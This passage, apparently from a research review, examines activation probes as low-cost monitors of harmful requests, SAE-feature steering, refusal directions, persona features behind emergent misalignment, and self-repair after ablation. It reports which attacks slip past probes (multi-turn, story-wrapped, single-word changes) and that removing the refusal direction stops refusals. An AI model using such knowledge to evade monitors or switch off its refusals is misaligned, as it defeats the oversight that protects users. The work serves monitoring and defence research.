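Taking the highest score avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of being flagged. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, which used the highest scores, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

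They settled on a compromise called a rolling attention probe. It passes each token's vector through a small neural network, averages the scores within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Each average gives more weight to tokens that the probe has learned to treat as relevant.

Cunningham and colleagues faced a related problem. Their probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but their labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins with a harmless passage, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that passage as harmful too. They therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's score for harm was highest. The two methods worked better together than either did alone.

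The best method depends on what the probe has to detect. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, where the evidence is often spread over the whole text. Averaging across tokens did nearly as well as their best probe, and reading only the last token consistently did badly.

### False alarms, misses and cost

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on only 3,175 examples, none of them long, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

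| | Linear probe, average score | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
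| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The rolling attention probe did about as well as Flash on short attacks and better on long ones, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed about twice as many as Flash of the attacks that unfold over several turns or hide in a story. The paper says a close variant of this probe outperformed every language model tested, but in its full results Flash has the lower overall error, 2.04% against 2.50%. The uncertainty on such figures is wide. The best arrangement accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% of requests to Flash.

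Anthropic's system also has two stages. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run an earlier classifier on every exchange. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

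Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the probe's false-alarm rate is about 5.5%. That is far too high for blocking requests, but low enough for a first-stage monitor to save most of the classifier's computation. An alarm that went off whenever a hub was active would save almost none, because it would go off on 95% of harmless inputs in the earlier example.

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. The probe used about a millionth of the compute that the larger language models needed. Individual words could also fool it. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency".

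### Selected features against the whole vector

None of these probes reads SAE features. A probe might still work better on a few well-chosen features than on thousands of unlabelled numbers, especially when there are few training examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained a probe on only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

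They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no average benefit with very few examples or very unequal classes. With incorrect training labels, an SAE probe did worse on average than an ordinary one.

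An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to weak baselines. Their SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of tasks when both read the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used the highest activation across all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

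Kramár and colleagues later tested their probes on 12 of the same tasks, with the same model. Probes that read every token beat Kantamneni and colleagues' ordinary last-token probe by about 3 percentage points of AUC, so SAE probes must now beat a stronger baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one study, by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on safety-related data, but the ordinary probes in that study read only one token.

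Selected features can also fail when the inputs change. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found similar gaps within a single language. They had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on those too. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts. How often a feature was active had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how reliably it responded.

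These results make it unlikely that a probe on a small set of hubs would outperform a probe on the whole vector. Kantamneni and colleagues used labelled examples to choose features that separate the two classes, and probes on those features still did worse than probes on the whole vector. Hubs are chosen without labelled examples, so they are less likely to separate the classes well.

### Readable information that the model doesn't use

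A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, and later layers use only the first. If the second is 1 on harmful texts and 0 on harmless ones, a probe on it classifies every text correctly, yet changing that entry does not affect the model's output.

Such a probe works as an alarm while the coincidence lasts, but further training could erase the second entry without changing the model's behaviour. Coincidences in the data are a similar risk. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, a feature separated AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI-written examples were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

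A control task checks how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Researchers give every word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "apple" and 0 for "river", and train the same kind of probe to recover these labels. If the probe does almost as well on these labels as on the real property, it is flexible enough to learn nearly any labelling, and its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence of how the model organises information.

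An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. One method removes the probe's direction w from the activation vector:

new x = x − [(x · w) / (w · w)] w

For example, if x = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then x · w = 4 and w · w = 2, so the new vector is (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). Its dot product with w is zero, so this probe can no longer distinguish it from any other vector treated the same way. If this removal changes the model's behaviour and removing a random direction of similar strength has little effect, the model was probably using the information. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may not use the information, or may hold another copy elsewhere.

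Researchers can also test features by changing the text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took text with no reasoning and inserted a few of the words that each feature responded to most. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45 and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. No feature reliably tracked reasoning in all of these tests.

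Probes on the whole vector can make the same mistake, as the "emergency" example shows, and probes on hubs could too. Tests of a monitor need to include harmless examples that contain the suspicious words and harmful examples that don't.

### Probes on correlation graphs

One kind of probe does read connections. Zheng and colleagues trained a probe on the correlations between all pairs of units in a layer, instead of on the activations, to predict a model's perplexity on passages of 256 to 1,024 tokens. They used about 10,000 passages per model and measured success by R², the share of the variation in perplexity between passages that the predictions explain.

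In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the better graph probe reached an R² of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.40 to 0.43 for the better activation probe. Even with only the strongest 1% of correlations, R² stayed above 0.6. The researchers conclude that a model's pattern of connections contains much more information about its performance than its activations do.

The comparison is probably unfair to activations. Zheng and colleagues describe the baseline as average activation for two other tasks, predicting an artwork's date and a place's location, and the perplexity baseline is probably the same. Averaging discards a lot of information. A unit that alternates between +1 and −1 has the same average as one that stays at 0, so no probe applied after averaging can distinguish them, although their correlations with other units may be very different.

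A fairer baseline would apply a small neural network to each token's vector and average the results. This would suit the task well because perplexity is calculated from the prediction error at each token. In Kramár and colleagues' results, probes on the same layer missed anywhere from none to 99% of the long attacks, depending on how they combined tokens. Graphs also had a smaller advantage on the other two tasks. For predicting the location of places, the best R² in Qwen2.5-0.5B was 0.71 from the graph and 0.64 from activations.

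Computing the graph adds little to the model's own computation, but storing it takes a lot of memory. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 units per layer, which makes about 13 million pairs. Updating a running total for each pair takes about 26 million operations per token, about 2,600 times as many as a linear probe on one layer but only about a thousandth of what the model itself uses. At four bytes per pair, the totals take up about 52 megabytes for every conversation in progress, whereas a linear probe can keep a single running score. Correlations also need many tokens to become reliable, so a graph-based alarm would be slow to react.

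A monitor wouldn't need this probe to find the perplexity, which can be calculated directly from the probabilities the model has already produced. The result matters more as evidence that relations between units carry information. It doesn't show that hubs carry most of that information, because the probe could use any of the correlations. Comparing a probe trained on the hubs' correlations with one trained on an equal number of other correlations would test whether they do.

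### Monitors that turn activity into text

Probes detect only what engineers have thought to label. Tools that translate activations into words could also reveal problems that nobody has defined in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained Claude to describe its own activations in ordinary language. They then gave this tool to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The agents did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data, although the tool's descriptions aren't always accurate.

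The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool that Anthropic used in its work on a "global workspace", translates a layer's activations into words with a single linear map. The map is an average of many derivatives, which measure how later activity changes when activity at that layer changes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters, averaging the derivatives separately for each cluster, and giving little weight to clusters that produce poor readings.

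Of these tools, the lens comes closest to using connectivity, because its derivatives, like the edges of an attribution graph, measure how earlier activity influences later activity. But the lens also shows which words the activity makes more likely. A hub ranking loses that information because it adds up all of a feature's effects.

Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He argues that concern about such declines makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

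### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares probes on hub features with probes on random features and on features chosen by their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues come closest, in a small experiment that included no hubs. For each of three tasks, they took eight features that separated the classes and had a language model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved AUC on altered inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. They concluded that the third task needed all eight.

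A full comparison could use six probes on the same layer, five of them with 50 features each.

| What the probe reads | What a comparison with the hub probe would show |
|---|---|
| The features with the highest fan-out | (this is the hub probe) |
| Random features | Whether hubs carry any extra information |
| Less connected features that are active as often and as strongly | Whether connectivity matters apart from activity |
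| Features whose descriptions match the harm | Whether labels are a better guide than connections |
| Features that best separate the training examples | What choosing features without examples costs |
| The whole activation vector | How far hubs fall short of current practice |

Before looking at any harmful examples, researchers would choose the hubs from a graph built on ordinary text. All six probes would use the same training data and combine tokens in the same way. The test data should come from other sources and include long prompts, other languages and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The main result would be the share of harmful texts that each probe misses at a fixed false-alarm rate.

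The test sets would have to be large. With 1,000 harmful texts, the difference between missing 20% and missing 25% of them is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is reasonably clear. Setting a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000 harmless texts, which would produce around 100 false alarms. Researchers should also repeat the comparison for several kinds of harm and with retrained SAEs, since retraining may change which features are hubs.

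Even if hubs do worse in this comparison, they could still be useful alongside other features. To test whether they add information the others lack, researchers could add the 50 hubs to the 50 features that best separate the examples, and compare the result with adding 50 random features instead.

Hubs can be found without labelled harmful examples, but all of these probes need them, so the comparison does not measure that advantage. A second experiment could. Researchers would record the normal range and combinations of hub activity on harmless traffic, then raise an alarm whenever the activity was unusual. They would build similar alarms from random features and from the whole activation vector, and test all three on kinds of harm they had not used to build them. If the hub-based alarm detected more of these harms than the other two at the same false-alarm rate, hubs would be useful for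 detecting dangers that nobody has labelled yet.

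## Whether behaviour can be steered at a hub without wider damage

Steering the wrong feature changes what the model does, while monitoring the wrong one raises false alarms without changing the model's behaviour. Steering a hub affects much of the network, which helps if most of the affected features contribute to the behaviour an engineer wants to change and does harm if they contribute to something else.

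### A measure of the trade-off

Suppose a hub feeds 100 later features and a more specific feature feeds four, all with equal weights, and only one feature in each group drives the behaviour. Steering either by the same amount has the same effect on the feature that drives the behaviour, but steering the hub also disturbs 99 other features, compared with three for the specific feature. The hub's disadvantage is smaller if its connection to the driving feature is unusually strong, or if many of the other 99 also serve the behaviour.

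Engineers can measure the damage without a graph by running tests that have nothing to do with the target:

selectivity = change in the target behaviour / average change on unrelated tests

| Invented example | Hub | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, before and after steering | 60%, 10% | 60%, 30% |
| Average loss on unrelated tests | 20 points | 1 point |
| Selectivity | 50 / 20 = 2.5 | 30 / 1 = 30 |

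The selectivity ratio can mislead by itself. A feature that moves the target by 0.1 points and everything else by 0.001 has a selectivity of 100, but its effect on the target is too small to be useful. A fair comparison would adjust the steering strength so that each feature changes the target by the same amount. It would also report the worst result on any unrelated test, since an average can hide severe damage to one ability.

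Selectivity also depends on how strongly the engineer steers the model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) fixed one feature of the small model Phi-3 Mini at a high value to make the model refuse more unsafe requests. They found this feature among fewer than 100 that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail.

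| | No steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Selectivity measured against MMLU alone is 3.2 at a value of 10 and 1.1 at 12. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increases refusals by 5 points and lowers MMLU accuracy by 23 points. The written instruction has a selectivity of 14 but achieves only a third of the gain in refusals.

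Phi-3 Mini never refused a benchmark question, so extra refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features are entangled with general abilities. The clamping itself may also lower accuracy, because it forces the feature on during arithmetic problems where it would normally be inactive. Holding an unrelated feature at the same value would help separate these explanations. The researchers didn't choose the feature by its connections, so the damage can't be attributed to a high fan-out.

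### Scaling a memory circuit

Mao and colleagues tried to improve an agent's memory by amplifying features in the two circuits that write and read stored facts. They multiplied the activations of the features that account for 80% of the attribution in those circuits, including features outside the shared hub, and ran the whole memory system. The table shows fact recall, where 1 is perfect.

| Multiplier | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
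|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.838 | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| 0 (removed) | 0.794 | 0.240 | 0.968 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 0.218 | 0.932 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.866 | 0.918 | 0.964 |

Only the 8-billion-parameter model improved at every amplification strength, and it gained at most 3 points, whereas it lost 66 when the features were removed. Its question-answering accuracy rose from 57.4% to 59.8% at fivefold amplification but fell to 56.2% at tenfold. So amplifying a circuit can bring little improvement even when the circuit is essential.

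The 4-billion-parameter model's collapse in recall at fivefold amplification is hard to interpret because recall recovered completely at tenfold. The 14-billion-parameter model and one smaller than both showed the same dip and recovery. Scaling random features changed recall by less than a point, so ordinary noise doesn't explain the dip. Damage that grows with strength doesn't explain it either, because it wouldn't disappear when the strength doubled. An engineer who tested only the tenfold setting would have judged the intervention safe.

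Mao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between models to how widely computation is spread across each model's features. They ablated between five and 100 of the features that recur most in the Write circuit, and measured how much further the probability of the model's answer fell than when they ablated random features. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ten features produced a gap of 0.697, which is 96% of the maximum of 0.729. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap kept growing, and the 0.224 produced by ten features was 63% of the 0.358 produced by 100. In the largest model, ten features produced a gap of 0.351, which is 82% of the maximum of 0.426, reached with 50 features.

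This supports the idea that larger models spread the computation over more features than the 4-billion-parameter model does, so steering a small set of them has less effect. It doesn't explain which model could be steered. The researchers say steering works where a circuit is both concentrated and mature, but by this measure the 8-billion-parameter model is the least concentrated of the three. They also didn't report how amplification affected abilities unrelated to memory, so its selectivity is unknown.

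### Groups chosen by their role

In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues grouped neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by what they do in attribution graphs, rather than by how many connections they have. Two neurons belong together if the same words in the prompt activate them and they make the same possible answers more or less likely.

This produced 64 clusters on questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. When asked about Dallas, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating most of the clusters hardly changed this, but ablating one that responds to the word "capital" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Ablating another, which responds to Dallas, lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The "capital" cluster apparently makes the model name a city instead of a state, and the Dallas cluster apparently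 helps it find the right state.

The "capital" cluster is the more powerful and more general of these clusters. The model already tends to say "Georgia" when the correct answer is Atlanta, and ablating this cluster raised the probability of that error to 96.5%. Engineers could use such a cluster to control the kind of answer the model gives for many states at once, but not to change only the answer about Texas. These tests all concern state capitals, so they don't show what the ablations do to other tasks.

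Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without steering, 28% of the replies gave harmful advice and 5% were incoherent. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised these figures to 90% and 13%. Silencing 13 neurons that respond to "pills" and normally steer the model towards caution raised them to 88% and 21%. Selectivity, here the rise in harmful advice divided by the rise in incoherence, is about 8 for the first change and 4 for the second.

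Silencing a group of 51 neurons gave even better results on this prompt, eliminating both harmful and incoherent replies. But the researchers think this group supports instruction-following in general, so the model may have become safe on this prompt by becoming less useful on others. Counting incoherent replies wouldn't detect that.

### Features that detect and features that change output

A feature can respond reliably to a concept and still be useless for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two abilities separately in Gemma 2 models. For each SAE feature, they calculated which 20 vocabulary tokens its decoder vector promotes most. The input score is the share of those tokens among the ones that most strongly activate the feature. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked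 at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability after steering, minus the same quantity before steering

One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

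Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. This is a problem for steering at hubs. If language models resemble Geneformer, ranking features by raw fan-out would favour early layers, where features mostly detect words and seldom control which words the model produces.

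The distinction also matters to the dispute over whether SAE features are useful for steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperform SAE features. Its score combines how well the text expresses the requested concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instruction, so it penalises methods that damage the model. Arad and colleagues repeated the test after discarding features with an output score below 0.1.

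| Method | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, *AxBench* result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Best SAE-free method of steering by a vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered result with the benchmark's original one. The filter raised the score of their own unfiltered run by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also drops concepts whose features fail it, while the other methods had to handle every concept. Even so, discarding random features in a related test gave no significant improvement, so the output score identifies better features to steer. A plain request in the prompt still worked about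 twice as well as steering.

Later work also disputes the benchmark's conclusion. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same Gemma model and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour isn't the best strategy. Because an SAE may split one concept among several features, the paper suggests also including features whose vectors point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour. Both this approach and the output score select features by their relation to the desired result, not by their number of connections.

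### Persona features

The output score suits concepts that appear as particular words, such as "hair". Researchers have found single features that control malice, even though malice isn't tied to particular words. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after such training. From an SAE with 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions. They steered the original model with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent, and kept the ten that made it most malicious. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by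 morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

The result also holds in models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open-weight models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to nearly normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified persona directions before any misaligned model existed and tested them against matched random directions, which makes the directions less likely to be only a by-product of the bad training.

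A persona feature has broad effects because one character trait affects advice on medicine, money and law. But Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts without increasing factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase them. Suppressing only the toxic persona feature could therefore leave factually wrong advice in place.

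These features may also be useful for monitoring, at least of whole models. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the study's aligned models from its misaligned ones. The feature's activity rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

It's harder to judge how narrow the control is. The 10% limit on incoherent replies rules out a broken model, but a coherent model can still get worse at mathematics, as Phi-3 Mini did. Measuring selectivity would require scores on ordinary tasks at the same steering strength.

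### The refusal direction

The best-known candidate for a single control point is a direction in the residual stream that governs refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing this direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Later studies found that refusal has more than one direction. In every model it tested, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cone-shaped regions, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. The cosine similarity between two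 of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

Despite these differences, all 11 directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Gemma 2 9B along any of the directions made it refuse 92 to 100% of the harmful requests and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. The two rates also rose together at weaker settings. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, with one producing moral objections and another terse expressions of confusion.

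If we treat refusals of harmless requests as the damage, selectivity is therefore about 1. The refusal direction strongly controls whether the model refuses, but it doesn't make the model better at choosing when to refuse. SAE features weren't selective either. Steering Llama 3 with ten features associated with refusing to help with crimes raised refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 59%, and refusals of harmless ones from 50% to 98%.

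Steering can also harm a model's ability to predict ordinary text. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that steering raised perplexity on a general collection of text from 12.8 to 17.6 in Gemma 2 2B, from 12.0 to 15.8 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 9.5 to 11.5 in Qwen 3 8B.

Using fewer of the vector's entries didn't reduce this damage. When the researchers kept only nine of the 3,072 entries in Llama, the model still answered 83% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 87% under the full vector, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose further, to 20.9. The nine entries also largely failed to make the model refuse. It answered 96% of harmless requests, compared with 3% under the full vector.

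### Fan-out or relevance

The refusal and persona directions may work because they connect to so much of the network, or because they are closely tied to the behaviour. Cheng and colleagues published numbers that allow a rough estimate of the refusal direction's reach. They traced how steering at one layer affects later attention heads and MLPs, then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved 85% of the effect. This set contained 8 to 11% of all the connections after that layer. Its share of the connections that come directly from the steered layer was higher, and works out at 38% in Gemma, 58% in Llama and 62% in Qwen.

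The direction has a high fan-out by this count, although nobody has made the same count for other directions. Attribution graphs usually treat attention patterns as fixed, which probably matters little here. When the researchers held attention patterns at their unsteered values, steering lost only 9% of its effect on average, so refusal steering works mainly by changing what information attention heads copy, rather than which tokens they attend to.

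But reach can't be enough, because any vector added to the residual stream arrives at the same later components, and most vectors don't control refusal. When Joad and colleagues steered with random SAE features, refusal changed much less and didn't rise steadily with strength. Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors in three ways. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections they relied on overlapped by about 90% or more. A random set of connections twice as large as the one needed preserved less than 10% of the effect. The successful vectors all feed into the part of the network that produces refusals.

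The way researchers found these control points also favours relevance to the behaviour. They compared harmful with harmless requests, or a model before and after bad training, and kept the candidates that changed the behaviour when steered. Nobody reported the persona features' fan-out. A high fan-out could simply result from controlling a broad behaviour, since refusing a request changes nearly every word of the reply.

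Researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing pairs of features in the same layer that contribute equally to a behaviour but have very different fan-outs. They would steer each feature until the behaviour changed by the same amount, then compare how much performance fell on unrelated tests. If the features with higher fan-out caused more damage, high fan-out would help identify features that are risky to steer. If they needed weaker steering and caused less damage, hubs would be better control points.

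### Steering only when a monitor raises an alarm

An engineer can also reduce the damage by steering less often. O'Brien and colleagues mention a proposal by Lee and colleagues to steer towards refusal only under certain conditions. Detection and control can then use different features. *Minionese* cites Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a monitor could check the harm direction and trigger steering along the refusal direction.

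Steering only after a monitor raises an alarm could be much more selective. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, like the specific feature in the earlier monitoring example, and its errors are unrelated to the effects of steering. If it switched on the Phi-3 Mini refusal feature at a value of 10 only after an alarm, the gain in refusals of unsafe requests would fall from 32 points to 19. The average loss on MMLU would fall from 10 points to 0.1, and the rise in refusals of safe requests would fall from 35 points to 0.35. Selectivity against MMLU would rise from about 3 to about 190, with no change to the feature or its connections.

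## Whether the model works round a blocked feature

Steering a feature only after an alarm limits the side effects, but the behaviour may continue if the model can produce it another way. Researchers have found groups of neurons that can lose any one member without consequence, and at least one neuron that is essential to its group. A feature's number of connections doesn't show which case applies, so engineers have to ablate it to find out.

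### Why a transformer has more than one route

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a signal from an earlier layer can go through the next layer or bypass it. Three layers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output. Thirty-two layers give more than four billion, although most of them probably carry very little signal.

Several units can also write in the same direction. Suppose two neurons each add 2 along some direction, and a later feature becomes active when the total exceeds 1.5. Removing either neuron leaves 2, which keeps the later feature active without any other component changing its output to compensate. In other cases, the remaining components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

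### Self-repair after an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect*, an early study of self-repair, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's top answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less.

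In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 would lower the score by only about 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate like this from dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, but this model was trained without it.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured where the repair comes from. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads retrieve the name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, partly counteract them. The researchers ablated the retrieval heads and tracked the margin between the two names' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities):

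fall in margin = contribution removed − suppression released − backup from other components − effect of rescaling

The last term arises because the model rescales the residual stream before producing its output. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and rescaling for the rest.

They then compared models of different sizes after removing the same contribution from each.

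| Approximate values, in logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amount repaired | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Remaining fall in margin | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression before the ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smaller model repaired slightly more than it lost, while the larger one repaired about a quarter of its loss, partly because it had much less suppression to release. Blocking may be easier in larger models, at least for this task. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second family of models. But size can't be the only factor, because the 7-billion-parameter model in the 2023 study repaired far more than Pythia-12B did, on a different task and with a different kind of ablation.

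Self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair around one GPT-2 head grew stronger as researchers fine-tuned the model on the same name task. A blocker that works before fine-tuning may therefore need retesting afterwards.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components oppose a signal all the time and have less to oppose when the signal weakens, whereas the word "repair" suggests that the model detects damage and responds. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

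They varied the core's signal by degrees. At a dose λ of 1, the core neurons had their normal activity. At 0, they were halfway between their values for the true and false versions of a statement, and at −1 they had the value for the opposite version. Over this range, the contribution of a later component roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

If a component has an own value of 0.2 and a γ of −0.5, it contributes −0.3 to the right answer normally, 0.2 when the core carries no signal, and 0.7 when the signal is reversed. A component that responded only to serious damage would stay at −0.3 until the damage became serious, then rise. Lines fitted to the three doses above predicted the results at two further doses fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

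Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 52 opposed the core in this way and 16 reinforced it. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. But if the finding holds more widely, some later components will oppose even mild steering, and engineers could identify some of them in advance. The alignment between a component's weights and the core predicted the strength of its response fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.73).

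The core was also less of a chokepoint than its share of the effect suggests. With the core's signal reversed, all four models still favoured the right answer on average, but by a little under half the original margin.

Layers also counteract one another when nobody has intervened. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both layers' outputs have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers strengthened the earlier layer's output, the correction grew. They suggest this is one reason steering often requires extreme amplification. This pattern can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 models repair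 themselves but don't show it.

### Replaceable and irreplaceable neurons

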